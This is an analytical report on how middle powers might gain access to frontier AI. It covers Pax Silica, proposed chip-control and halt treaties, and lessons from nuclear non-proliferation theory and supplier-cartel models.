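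Their evidence on talent is weaker. They count 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who left those countries long ago and may now work for American companies. Being highly cited also doesn't show that someone can run a very large training project.

The project would still depend on American hardware. The *Blueprint* concedes in a note that sufficient computing power means "U.S.-produced GPUs" in practice, and says in another that the plans for European data centres assume continued access to them. A joint project could protect its members if Washington cut off models again, as it did in June 2026, but would protect them much less if Washington cut off chips.

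Politics may be a greater obstacle to a joint project than engineering. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, thinks the EU, Canada and Australia are the most likely founders, while Britain, Japan and South Korea depend too much on the United States for their security to be reliable members. He expects the United States to press members over trade and defence, or to offer one of them data centres and exemptions from export controls if it leaves. He proposes that members commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure in advance, in a form they cannot easily withdraw. Leicht describes himself as a sceptic and says readers can take the essay as either a plan or proof that the idea could never work.

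The United States already has an alternative for potential defectors from a joint project. It plans to integrate partner countries' leading AI companies with American technology through a "national champions initiative" in its AI export programme, according to the Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners*. A developer such as Mistral or Cohere would get chips and customers much sooner this way than by waiting for a dozen governments to agree on a budget.

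A year after the *Blueprint* appeared, countries have discussed joint projects more than they have built them. The EU's EUROPA consortium comes closest, but it is narrower than the partnership the *Blueprint* proposed. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that in October Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called for coalitions of like-minded countries to build AI as well as govern it. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) invited applications for about $10 million in grants, mostly of $100,000 to $2 million. The grants will pay for research on what middle powers should do, but they total at most a five-hundredth of the cost of a leading cluster.

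### Can a state reach the frontier without consent?

Recent Chinese models are the best evidence that a middle-sized state could train a comparable model itself. If the estimate of Kimi K3's training compute is right, a cluster the size of Sarvam's could have completed the model's final training run in about five months. Several European countries and South Korea could build such a cluster, and the compute needed to match a given model keeps falling.

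But the final training run uses only a small part of the compute a developer needs, and Moonshot had experienced researchers, which most newcomers lack. Money and chips haven't been enough even for some American companies. Leicht points out that xAI now rents computing power to Anthropic and that Meta's AI laboratory is still struggling. Neither South Korea nor France has a developer at the frontier, despite their easy access to American chips.

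These countries have also never had to manage without American consent, because they have it by default. BIS could withdraw it with a new rule. A state could stockpile chips before that happened, but they would fall behind newer ones within a few years.

Without American chips, a newcomer would have to turn to Huawei. Based on figures from Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, about 27,000 of Huawei's best chips could complete a training run like Kimi K3's in 90 days. That is over 13 times what Huawei offered Egypt but less than 2% of the Ascend chips it is expected to make in 2026. China could therefore probably equip one foreign developer for a run of this size, though its own companies would have fewer chips. The newcomer would then depend on Beijing's consent instead of Washington's, and no state has yet shown that it can reach the frontier without one or the other.

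Some states can at least harm a great power that refuses them. Winter-Levy considers a position at a chokepoint in the supply chain valuable in almost every future, and most valuable when the best models are far ahead. South Korea's memory chips probably protect its access to frontier AI better than its own models do. But withholding the chips would also hurt South Korea, because SK Hynix and Samsung would lose their best customers. Seoul could therefore more credibly threaten to withhold them in response to a cut-off than to win better terms in ordinary negotiations.

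## Coalitions and treaties that set terms for newcomers

South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would each find it costly to withhold their part of the chip supply chain alone. Together with the United States, they could decide which newcomers may buy advanced chips and on what conditions. They now belong to the American-led coalition Pax Silica, but its declarations contain no such conditions. Researchers have proposed treaties that would go much further, including one modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

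### Pax Silica

The United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on December 12, 2025. *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) covers the whole supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and frontier models. The signatories want to reduce "excessive dependencies", protect sensitive technologies and cooperate on investment security.

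In the declaration's most important line for a newcomer, the signatories say they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. The declaration does not define a trusted partner or mention any quantity of chips, and Singapore Law Watch describes it as non-binding.

NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* contains a tougher version in which members would build only networks free from the control of "entities of concern". Neither the Australian text nor the Government of Lithuania's *Pax Silica Declaration* includes that phrase, so the official wording does not commit signatories to keeping Huawei out.

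Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions* reports that the State Department's website listed 24 countries as signatories to the Pax Silica declaration some time after late July 2026. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counted 25 signatories by August. The counts would agree if Mondaq left out the European Union, which is not a country but joined in June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Other signatories include India, Germany, the Netherlands, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and the Philippines. Taiwan has endorsed the declaration in a joint statement with the United States but has not signed it.

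In June 2026, 35 countries signed a separate statement on AI opportunity, and some reports mistakenly give that number as the membership. In the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the signatories say they intend to work together to "expand access to AI compute". They also commit to supporting regulation that promotes innovation and investment.

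Membership in Pax Silica has not given any country a right to chips. Singapore was a founding signatory and signed a second Pax Silica declaration in San Francisco on November 15, 2026. The next day, BIS made it one of the five countries for which exporters need new licences. Israel is also a founding member, but the same rule made its chip designers ineligible for authorised status. Japan and India could import advanced chips without licences before they joined. The Emirates got easier access six months after joining, but they had also promised large investments and helped the United States in a war.

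In March 2026 the Carnegie Endowment noted that Pax Silica's offer of access, unlike the AI Diffusion Rule, had no licensing requirements. This meant little in practice because BIS could still impose licences on a member whenever it chose, as the November rule shows.

Ten governments, including India, Japan, South Korea, Qatar and the Emirates, signed the San Francisco Declaration. They agreed to safeguard sensitive technologies from illicit transfer. The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains* lists the five working groups they proposed, including one on supply-chain cooperation and another on the security of AI. Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration* suggests judging the agreement by whether it changes partners' access to chips, minerals and energy infrastructure.

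The coalition's funding is also uncertain. The State Department said in March that it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica fund for minerals, manufacturing and semiconductor infrastructure. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish that the department had spent any of it.

According to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026), the Emirates suggested a platform that would verify where American AI chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. This could matter more to newcomers than the fund. If exporters trusted the platform, a newcomer could offer evidence of good behaviour instead of assurances, but the newcomer would still need the United States to promise chips in return.

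### China's organisation and the US–China dialogue

In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang called for a World AI Cooperation Organization, and China offered to host its headquarters in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become the preserve of a few countries and companies, and he offered to share Chinese experience and products, especially with developing countries.

Like Pax Silica, the 2025 proposal offered cooperation but did not guarantee any quantity of chips, and Huawei could hardly have met such a guarantee anyway. China's offer of open models is more credible, because each additional download costs the developer almost nothing.

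The two great powers also talk directly. After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios. (The Tribune explains that the US government uses this term for AI because Trump signed an order renaming it.)

An incident channel could help the American and Chinese governments manage a crisis, but it does not settle which other countries may buy chips. A common policy on newcomers would require the two governments to agree on who may develop frontier AI, but American controls are designed to keep Chinese developers from doing so. If they did agree, countries such as Malaysia could no longer use an offer from one to get better terms from the other.

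### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, treats its members unequally. It recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. These five promised not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states acquire them. The other members promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

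In return, the treaty recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear technology, and members agree to exchange equipment, materials and information as fully as possible. All members, including the five, must also negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament.

Article III also binds suppliers. A member may export nuclear material, or equipment made specially for processing it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if the material comes under IAEA safeguards, the agency's system of records and inspections. Suppliers can therefore use access to nuclear technology as a reward for accepting safeguards.

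The newcomers' promises were also easier to verify than those of the five nuclear powers. Inspectors could check whether a newcomer was diverting uranium, but the treaty set no deadline for disarmament and appointed nobody to judge whether the five were negotiating in good faith.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes applying the rule on suppliers to AI chips. Its Secure Chips Agreement would work alongside a new International AI Agency, which would help set safety and security standards and monitor whether countries met them.

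The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have to join the agency first, because they make the chips. Belfield thinks these five would be enough to run the system, since other countries would then join to keep their access to chips. All five have now signed or endorsed Pax Silica. Belfield considers an agency without China more likely than one that includes it, given the rivalry between the United States and China, China's objections to the chip controls and American fears of espionage.

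Members would promise to regulate frontier developers at home and to track their most advanced chips. Belfield expects domestic rules to build on duties to notify the government before a frontier training run, protect model weights, report large data centres and share the results of safety tests. Members would also refuse to export large quantities of the best chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. Belfield and his co-authors estimate that the restriction would cover fewer than one in 400,000 chips.

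Suppose Indonesia wanted 50,000 chips for a frontier developer. It would have to pass the necessary laws and satisfy the agency before exporters could ship the chips. Each chip would have a unique number in a registry, and every company that handled it would report the transfer. Belfield thinks a basic registry could start with reports from only six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC. If auditors later found 5,000 chips missing, the last company recorded as holding them would be responsible.

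In a later stage, the chips would help with the checks. A server could send a chip an encrypted question and time the reply, which takes longer to arrive from farther away. A signal from Frankfurt to Beijing and back needs at least 50 milliseconds. That is much easier to measure than the few microseconds Belfield gives as the extra delay for a chip moved from Europe to China, in which light travels only about a kilometre. A fast reply proves that a chip is nearby, but a busy network can also slow replies. Even a perfect location check would not show that a developer in Shanghai was using a chip in Jakarta.

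Belfield also discusses chips that need a regularly renewed digital certificate to keep running at full speed. The supplier could refuse to renew the certificates of smuggled chips, making them far less useful. It could also switch off chips that a newcomer had bought lawfully, so owning chips would be hardly safer than renting them.

A compliant country would be allowed to buy large numbers of chips, but without a guaranteed quantity, price or delivery date. A country outside the agreement, or one that broke its rules, could not import chips in large numbers until the agency found it compliant. Belfield expects exclusion to hurt a country quickly because its existing chips would age.

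On these terms, the agreement is a form of integration, since a newcomer that meets the standards may train its own frontier models. But Belfield also proposes moving frontier training into one American-led project with allied governments and companies. He compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, which divides partners into tiers by what they pay. A partner's tier affects how much technology it receives and how early. If governments adopted both ideas, a compliant newcomer might become a junior partner in that project instead of an independent frontier developer.

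### A halt for everyone

Belfield would allow frontier development to continue under supervision. In 2025 Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and his colleagues drafted a treaty that would stop frontier development. They want to keep anyone from building artificial superintelligence until it can be built safely.

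Under the treaty, governments would locate most of the world's AI chips and make sure their owners did not use them for prohibited activities such as large-scale training. Limits on chips alone would weaken over time because developers keep finding ways to train models with less compute. If the compute needed for a given result keeps halving every eight months, then after four years a fixed limit would allow models that once required 64 times that much compute. The treaty would therefore also ban research likely to advance frontier AI.

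Scher (2026) explains in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could keep offering their existing models but could not continue frontier research. The great powers would accept the same halt as newcomers.

| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Secure Chips Agreement (proposed) | Halt treaty (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What newcomers give up | Nuclear weapons | Unsupervised frontier training | Frontier training and research |
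| What they receive | Access to peaceful nuclear technology | Permission to buy the best chips | The same halt for their rivals |
| What the strongest states give up | Transferring nuclear weapons | Unsupervised frontier training | Frontier training and research |
| Who checks | The IAEA, mainly in states without nuclear weapons | A new international agency | A technical body from the signatory states |

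### What the bargain depends on

The case for conditional access, as in the Secure Chips Agreement, rests on four premises: newcomers value access more than independence, inspectors can detect breaches, the great powers will punish violators even when they are friends, and the privileged states will keep their own promises. If the privileged states break their promises, newcomers have little reason to accept limits. A halt treaty depends less on newcomers valuing access, because its main benefit to them is that others are restrained, but it depends at least as much on the other three premises.

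Evidence from the Gulf states supports the premise about access, since G42 and Humain both turned away from Chinese hardware to get American chips. The evidence from Canada and Europe is more mixed because their governments are also funding their own developers. Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads Pax Silica, has called digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive", according to the Asia Society. Helberg, who represents the supplier country, wants other countries to rely on strong partnerships with the United States instead.

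A newcomer will also give up more for access if that access is secure. The cut-off of Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed that Washington could withdraw access from allies without warning. A treaty could make access more secure by obliging suppliers to sell to every compliant member, whereas Belfield's agreement would only permit such sales. An obligation would make membership much more attractive, but the United States would lose some of the leverage it used on the Emirates.

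### What inspectors could detect

The Secure Chips Agreement has the easier task, because a frontier training run needs a large cluster. Even so, small errors in a registry could matter. If inspectors lost track of 1% of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, or 200,000, a developer that gathered them all in one cluster could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks. But the cluster would need a few hundred megawatts of power, so inspectors would have other ways to find it.

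A ban on research would be much harder to check. Scher cites a study of the new algorithms behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had created around half of these algorithms with less than the equivalent of eight H100s. Eight H100s are about a hundredth of what a Chinese company may now rent without a licence. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of this size. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips, but it could make a lot of progress first.

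Scher lists 28 measures that could help, though he counts a few only as support for verification. They fall into four groups.

| Target | Number of measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Rewards for whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews |
| Known developers | 12 | Resident auditors, automated checks of research code |
| Known chips | 5 | Reviews of training methods, monitoring of what models are asked to do |
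| Spread of dangerous capabilities | 3 | Better security for models, algorithms and data |

Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would probably be the most effective against secret projects. Governments could set up rewards and protection for whistleblowers fairly soon, while most methods of checking what chips are doing need more research. He also recommends reviewing the training methods used on known clusters. A secret group might discover a better algorithm on a few chips, but it would risk exposure if it tried it on a large monitored system.

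The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a precedent for short-notice inspections, which its members cannot refuse. No member has ever demanded one, so states have shown that they will accept such a right in a treaty, but not that they will use it against each other.

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and AI could make it worse. Frontier research now depends on perhaps tens of thousands of people, some of whom might reveal a secret project. If AI systems become able to do the research themselves, such a project would need mainly chips and a capable model. Governments that want a verifiable research ban therefore have a reason to agree on one before that happens.

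### Whether the powerful would enforce the rules and follow them

Belfield argues that members would not tolerate a "compute haven", a country that attracted developers by letting them avoid safety rules. Such a country would undercut the members' own industries and might produce dangerous systems. Members therefore have good reason to want enforcement, but each supplier would still prefer that others bear the cost. Cutting off the Emirates, for example, would be expensive for the United States, while every other member would share the benefits.

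The new licences for Singapore show that Washington will restrict a friend, but it did so to keep chips from China, its main rival, and Singapore had not broken any common rule. The premise would have stronger support if the United States cut off a friendly country whose unsafe developer had no connection with China. The nuclear superpowers pressured their own allies, but how far that record applies to AI depends on why they did it.

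An expelled country might also turn to China if China stayed outside the agreement. Once Huawei had chips to spare, members would need China's cooperation to punish a violator effectively.

Enforcing the rules against the United States would be harder still. In principle, Taiwan could refuse to make chips for American companies that broke the rules, but it relies on the United States for its security. American compliance would therefore depend mostly on domestic politics. The June 2026 statement on AI opportunity calls on signatories to favour light regulation, whereas Belfield's proposed agreement would make stricter regulation a condition of receiving chips.

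A halt would require the United States to give up its lead and trust inspectors to find Chinese violations. China would have to stop while its models were still behind. Each government might agree if it feared superintelligence more than it feared the other, but neither could rely on that fear lasting through a change of leadership.

### The objection from inequality

Critics of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have long complained that it divides the world into states that are allowed to have a dangerous technology and states that are not. Belfield acknowledged that his agreement could draw the same objection. He expected the Emirates and Saudi Arabia in particular to resent limits on their access to chips.

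He replies that the inequality already exists. The United States decides who may buy advanced chips, and critics have to compare the agreement with that system. Under his proposal, an excluded country would at least know what it had to do to be admitted. He makes the same point about China, which had no legal route to advanced chips when he wrote in 2024.

The reply is strongest for countries that now depend on case-by-case licences. Saudi Arabia, for example, would exchange a negotiation with Washington for a published standard it could meet. The reply is much weaker for France or South Korea, which would face conditions they do not face now. The Emirates have obtained special status through their own agreement with the United States and might not want to exchange it for a common rule. Washington has allowed some H200 sales to China since January 2026, so China is no longer as completely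 excluded as Belfield assumed.

His agreement also differs from the nuclear treaty in that it creates no permanent class of privileged states. A country that was not at the frontier in 2024 could still reach it in 2030 if it met the standards and could afford the chips. The deeper inequality would remain, since a few countries would still make the chips and the rest would have to buy them.

A halt treaty would apply the same legal limits to everyone but could preserve the existing order more firmly, because American companies could keep selling the models they had already trained while newcomers could not train competitors. Supporters can answer that newcomers would also suffer if someone built an uncontrollable system, and that a race would probably leave them further behind. A newcomer that accepted this argument would still have good reason to demand guaranteed access to the existing models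 during the halt.

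## The number of great powers: theory and the nuclear record

A treaty on AI chips would need great powers to enforce it, and their success may depend on how many there are. Political scientists call a system unipolar if it has one great power, bipolar if it has two and multipolar if it has more. Nuclear weapons are the best-documented case of great powers trying to keep a technology from newcomers, and the record covers a bipolar and a unipolar period. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe 2019) concludes that a single great power restricts the spread best and that several rivals restrict it worst. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) concludes that two rivals can restrict it together if most other states comply willingly.

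### Sellers, buyers and regulators

Gheorghe, a political scientist, assumes that some states want the bomb, mainly for their security, and asks how they obtain the means to build it. They can develop the technology alone or with partners, buy it, smuggle it, capture it in war or get it through an international agency. Buying contributed, to varying degrees, to the programmes of eight of the ten states that have built nuclear weapons.

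Her first premise is that suppliers compete for market share. A contract for one is a loss for the others, so each has reason to improve its offer.

The second is that buyers take advantage of this and can get lower prices, better equipment and looser terms of use. The terms matter most, because a seller that insists on inspections may lose the contract to one that does not. Even a buyer that negotiates with only one seller benefits, since the seller knows the buyer could go elsewhere. A buyer's power depends mostly on how good its second-best offer is. Gheorghe calculates that a buyer with ten possible suppliers can choose 210 different groups of four to set against each other, but that number exaggerates the buyer's power.

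The third premise is that great powers want to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and that a supplier cartel is their best means of doing so. Members of such a cartel agree to sell only on common restrictive terms. The most important terms concern enrichment and reprocessing, the two processes that produce uranium or plutonium pure enough for a bomb. Because a state cannot build a bomb with a reactor alone, the cartel can ban sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants while its members continue to sell reactors under inspection. Sanctions, air strikes and threats to abandon an ally work less well without a cartel, because the target can buy replacements for what it has lost from a willing seller.

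The last premise is that a cartel is more likely to succeed when there are fewer great powers. A single great power needs no rival's agreement and can put heavy pressure on suppliers. Two great powers each lead a stable camp of allies, whose exports they can watch. With three or more, each is tempted to leave enforcement to the others, and any of them can block a decision that requires unanimity. Fierce rivalry also makes success less likely, because each great power may gain from undermining the others' efforts.

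These premises lead to five predictions.

| Great powers | Rivalry | Control over suppliers | Spread of the bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several | Intense | Very weak | Sharp rise |
| Two | Intense | Weak | Steep growth |
| Several | Mild | Limited | Moderate rise |
| Two | Mild | Strong | Slowdown |
| One | None | Very strong | Levels off |

In this ranking, rivalry matters more than the number of great powers, since several powers on good terms do better than two bitter rivals. Some of the predictions would be hard to tell apart in practice, because nobody has specified how a "sharp rise" would differ from "steep growth".

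### Counting nuclear states

To test the theory, Gheorghe identified the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants, using documents from twenty archives. She then compared this trade with the number of nuclear states in three periods.

| Period | Great powers and rivalry | New nuclear states |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–74 | Two, intense rivalry | 7 |
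| 1975–90 | Two, mild rivalry | 2 |
| 1991–2014 | One | 1 (North Korea), while South Africa gave up its weapons |

The figures fit the predictions, but less well than they seem to. The first period lasted almost twice as long as the second. Its seven newcomers also include the United States and the Soviet Union, the powers that were supposed to restrict the others. Excluding those two from the count, a new nuclear state appeared about every six years in the first period and every eight in the second.

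The comparison also depends on when India is counted as a nuclear state. Gheorghe counts it from its first nuclear test in 1974, which India called a peaceful explosion, but some scholars do not. If India is counted only from its open weapons tests in 1998, the first period has one newcomer every seven and a half years, almost the same rate as the second, and the period after 1991 has two newcomers instead of one.

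The trade data are stronger evidence. Sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants fell steeply after 1975, and the few remaining sales came with strict inspections. Fewer states also sought nuclear weapons or tried to become "hedgers", states that could build a bomb at short notice. Twelve states sought one or the other between 1975 and 1980. By 2014, Saudi Arabia was the only state still aspiring to become a hedger.

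### How India played off its suppliers

India's purchases show how a buyer can exploit competition. In 1951 France agreed to help India study and then build a research reactor. Indian officials told other Western suppliers enough about the talks to keep them interested, and a British official worried that his country was "running a bad third to the French and the Americans". In 1955 Britain gave India the designs for its first research reactor, with a better type of fuel and more Indian control than France had offered.

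India used the Cold War in the same way. Homi Bhabha, the head of India's nuclear programme, accepted an invitation to Moscow in July 1955, while American officials were arranging to supply a research reactor. His government neither confirmed nor denied that it had reached an agreement there. Indian officials later volunteered details of what the Soviet Union could offer, so that the Americans would have to match it.

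In 1956, the United States and Canada completed a deal to supply India with the CIRUS reactor. American companies also built India's first nuclear power stations and played a key role in setting up its first reprocessing plant. India refused to place the imported facilities under international inspection and made separate arrangements with each seller. It produced plutonium in 1964, and used the Canadian reactor and American reprocessing technology to make the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test.

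The case supports Gheorghe's claim that rivalry weakened control, since Washington sold to India partly because it feared Moscow would. It is weaker evidence for commercial competition. Canadian records that Gheorghe cites describe CIRUS as part of an aid commitment, so winning market share may not have been Canada's main reason for supplying it. India also bought most of the equipment before it had a strong motive to build a bomb. Gheorghe thinks that motive came mainly from China's first nuclear test in 1964.

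### The cartel and South Korea

India's nuclear test alarmed the suppliers, and in 1975 the United States and the Soviet Union began to organise the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a cartel whose members coordinate their nuclear exports. France and West Germany joined reluctantly, under pressure from both superpowers. In January 1976 the group adopted guidelines against selling enrichment and reprocessing plants to countries that did not already have them.

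South Korea was one of the first countries affected. It had begun seeking a nuclear option in 1969, when President Nixon told American allies to do more for their own defence. It arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France and heavy-water reactors from Canada.

The United States first offered South Korea a share in a multinational reprocessing centre. South Korea welcomed the offer as another chance to play suppliers off against each other, so American officials put pressure on the suppliers instead. France agreed to withdraw its plant if it received compensation. Canada threatened to withhold its reactors unless South Korea cancelled the French deal. The United States threatened to stop funding the reactors it had already sold to South Korea. South Korea started to back down in January 1976 and ended its effort by 1981.

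This is good evidence that coordinated suppliers can stop a newcomer. It is weaker evidence about relations between the great powers, because the effort consisted mostly of the United States pressing its own allies. The United States might have succeeded even if its rivalry with the Soviet Union had been at its worst.

The United States strengthened the cartel after 1991, when inspectors and coalition forces learned how far Iraq's secret nuclear programme had got. Members agreed to ban sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants, and to require inspections of all of a buyer's nuclear facilities. But even in the unipolar period, one supplier outside the group could do a lot of damage, as when North Korea and Iran both obtained enrichment technology from Pakistan.

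Gheorghe's later book, *Market of Doom*, keeps the same three periods and basic explanation. She calls the market competitive until 1974, regulated until 1990 and tightly controlled until 2014. The main change is a wider range of cases, with China and Israel added as successful early buyers and Brazil and Iraq as states that started too late. By her count, more than thirty states have sought the bomb, so at least two-thirds failed or gave up.

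The new cases make it less likely that India and South Korea were exceptions. However, they add no new great-power systems to compare, because every country in the book lived through the same Cold War and period of American dominance. China is also an awkward example because its main foreign supplier was the Soviet Union, a great power that was supposed to restrict the market but had helped an ally towards the bomb.

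### Other explanations for the slowdown

Early (2020) reviews Gheorghe's article and offers two simpler explanations for the slower spread of nuclear weapons. One is that international rules accumulated, starting with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Later came the Nuclear Suppliers Group, regional nuclear-weapon-free zones, the 1996 test-ban treaty and a 2004 UN resolution that obliged every state to control sensitive exports. These rules could have slowed the spread regardless of how many great powers there were.

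The other explanation is that suppliers learned from experience. In the 1950s the United States promoted civilian nuclear technology abroad without fully understanding the risks. India's nuclear test made those risks clearer, and Early thinks suppliers will never again be as willing to sell enrichment and reprocessing technology.

Gheorghe could answer that the great powers wrote many of the rules and pressed other states to accept them, so the rules may be how polarity has its effect. This answer fits the suppliers' group well but the Non-Proliferation Treaty less well, because the treaty opened for signature in 1968, seven years before her period of mild rivalry begins.

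The later dates are also a problem. Gheorghe follows historians who call 1975 to 1990 a "long détente", but those years include the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the tensions of the early 1980s. She quotes Mark Hibbs, an expert on nuclear trade, who writes that the superpowers ran the suppliers' group together without interruption throughout the Cold War. If they could do so in 1983, intense rivalry does not always prevent a cartel from working.

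Rivalry did weaken enforcement in some cases. Pakistan was one of the two states that acquired nuclear weapons in those years. The United States needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, and Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, said of the American objections to Pakistan's nuclear programme that "we will now set that aside for the time being".

Changes in demand are another difficulty for Gheorghe's theory, which starts with states that already want the bomb. Fewer states may have tried to buy the technology after 1975 because fewer wanted it. Romania, her third case, shows how hard it is to separate changes in demand from the effects of the cartel. It bought plutonium-extraction equipment from France in 1978, after the cartel had formed, and extracted a small amount of plutonium in 1985. Gheorghe attributes the programme's end to a stronger cartel after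 the Cold War. But Nicolae Ceaușescu, the dictator who had wanted the nuclear option, fell from power in 1989, at almost the same time as the system became unipolar.

In her data, the number of great powers changed only once, in 1991, long after the main fall in sales. The theory's boldest prediction is that nuclear weapons will spread faster in a multipolar world, but the multipolar period began only around 2014. Early would wait 10 to 20 years from 2020 before judging that prediction.

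Some early signs support it. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, published in January 2026, reports that Russia and China now block measures against Iran and North Korea that they once supported. Russia helped negotiate the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, but its cooperation largely collapsed after it invaded Ukraine in 2022 and came to depend on Iranian and North Korean arms. The United States contributed to the breakdown by leaving the Iran agreement in 2018. The brief also notes that the superpowers concluded many earlier agreements during periods of deep distrust, which supports Coe and Vaynman more than Gheorghe.

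### How two rivals can collude

Scholars had usually explained the Non-Proliferation Treaty either as a bargain that most states accepted freely or as a cartel that the superpowers imposed. Coe and Vaynman combined these explanations in a game-theoretic model, a mathematical description of what each side would choose given what it expects the others to do.

Most states in the model would rather few countries had the bomb, even if that means going without it themselves. They comply willingly as long as they expect the superpowers to stop the rest. A few states want the bomb regardless, and the superpowers have to coerce them. Coercion takes a lot of resources, so it is feasible only if there are few such states. The superpowers also have to act together, both to share the burden and to keep either one from quietly arming its clients while the other restrains its own.

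To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each superpower would spend up to 10 units of effort to keep the number of nuclear states small, and coercing one state takes 4. A superpower acting alone could stop two states. If the superpowers split the effort equally, they could stop five. If thirty states could build a bomb and twenty-six comply willingly, stopping the other four takes 8 units from each superpower, and the arrangement holds. If only twenty comply, stopping the rest would take 20 units from each, and the arrangement fails. Failures can also spread, because each state that gets the bomb gives the willing ones a reason to reconsider.

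The model does not require the superpowers to be friends. Until well into the 1960s, both saw advantages in letting certain clients have the bomb. Coe and Vaynman argue that the superpowers lost interest because France and China became harder to control as they acquired nuclear weapons, and each superpower concluded that a nuclear ally could be a liability.

They document how the superpowers negotiated the treaty together, pressed other states to accept it and withheld help from states that sought the bomb. They call this collusion because much of it was private and came at the expense of particular countries. They also collected data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the treaty or broke its terms, and found support for the model's predictions. They conclude that the treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, whereas earlier studies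 had found little effect.

Several scholars assessed the article in *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), edited by Thomas Maddux and Diane Labrosse. The historian Leopoldo Nuti doubted that trouble with France and China had caused the change. He thought the Soviet Union cared most about keeping the bomb from West Germany. In his view, the superpowers cooperated because each could now destroy the other, which made a stable Europe more important to both than nuclear-armed allies.

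Nuti also objected that the model divides states into nuclear and non-nuclear, although many were in between, and that it cannot explain why the superpowers punished some programmes and tolerated others. The Soviet Union did not criticise India's 1974 test. West Germany had by then signed the treaty, and a nuclear India was useful against China. Collusion apparently depended on what else each superpower wanted at the time.

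Elisabeth Roehrlich, another historian, asked how the theory accounts for earlier cooperation, such as the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency by 1957. Julia Macdonald, a political scientist, pointed out that Coe and Vaynman built their model for two superpowers. The model leaves open whether a single superpower would bear the whole burden of enforcement, or whether China would collude with the United States as the Soviet Union did.

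Gheorghe, like Coe and Vaynman, expects two great powers to control suppliers well when their rivalry is mild. They disagree about whether the two powers can do so when it is intense, and the late 1960s and early 1980s suggest that this is sometimes possible. Coe and Vaynman also give weight to newcomers' own choices, which Gheorghe leaves out. Their argument implies that a great power should put some effort into making compliance attractive, because it lacks the resources to coerce everyone.

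### A textbook example of a supplier cartel

A standard economic model gives a simplified example of why the number of suppliers and the rivalry between them both matter. The model does not come from Gheorghe or from Coe and Vaynman.

Suppose *n* suppliers agree to sell only on the same restrictive terms and split a value *V* equally each period, so each earns *V/n*. A supplier that breaks the agreement by offering buyers looser terms takes all of *V* once, but the cartel then collapses and the supplier earns nothing afterwards. Let *d* be the discount factor, the weight a supplier puts on the next period compared with this one. A *d* of 0.9 means that 100 next period is worth 90 now.

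If a supplier keeps to the agreement for ever, it earns:

V/n × (1 + d + d² + …) = V / (n(1 − d))

Restraint is worthwhile if this is at least as much as the *V* it could take at once:

V / (n(1 − d)) ≥ V, so d ≥ 1 − 1/n

Two suppliers therefore need a discount factor of at least 0.5, three need 0.67 and five need 0.8. With more suppliers, each has a smaller share and is more tempted to take everything.

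Now suppose that a supplier also gains something from arming a client against a rival. If that gain is equal to *V*, breaking the agreement brings in 2*V*, and the condition becomes:

d ≥ 1 − 1/(2n)

| Number of suppliers | Discount factor needed without rivalry | Discount factor needed if arming a client adds V |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

Restraint is now as difficult for two rivals as for four suppliers without a rivalry, since 1 − 1/4 is also 0.75. It is easier for three suppliers without a rivalry than for two rivals, as Gheorghe's ranking implies, but harder for five. Her ranking therefore cannot hold for every combination of supplier numbers and rivalry.

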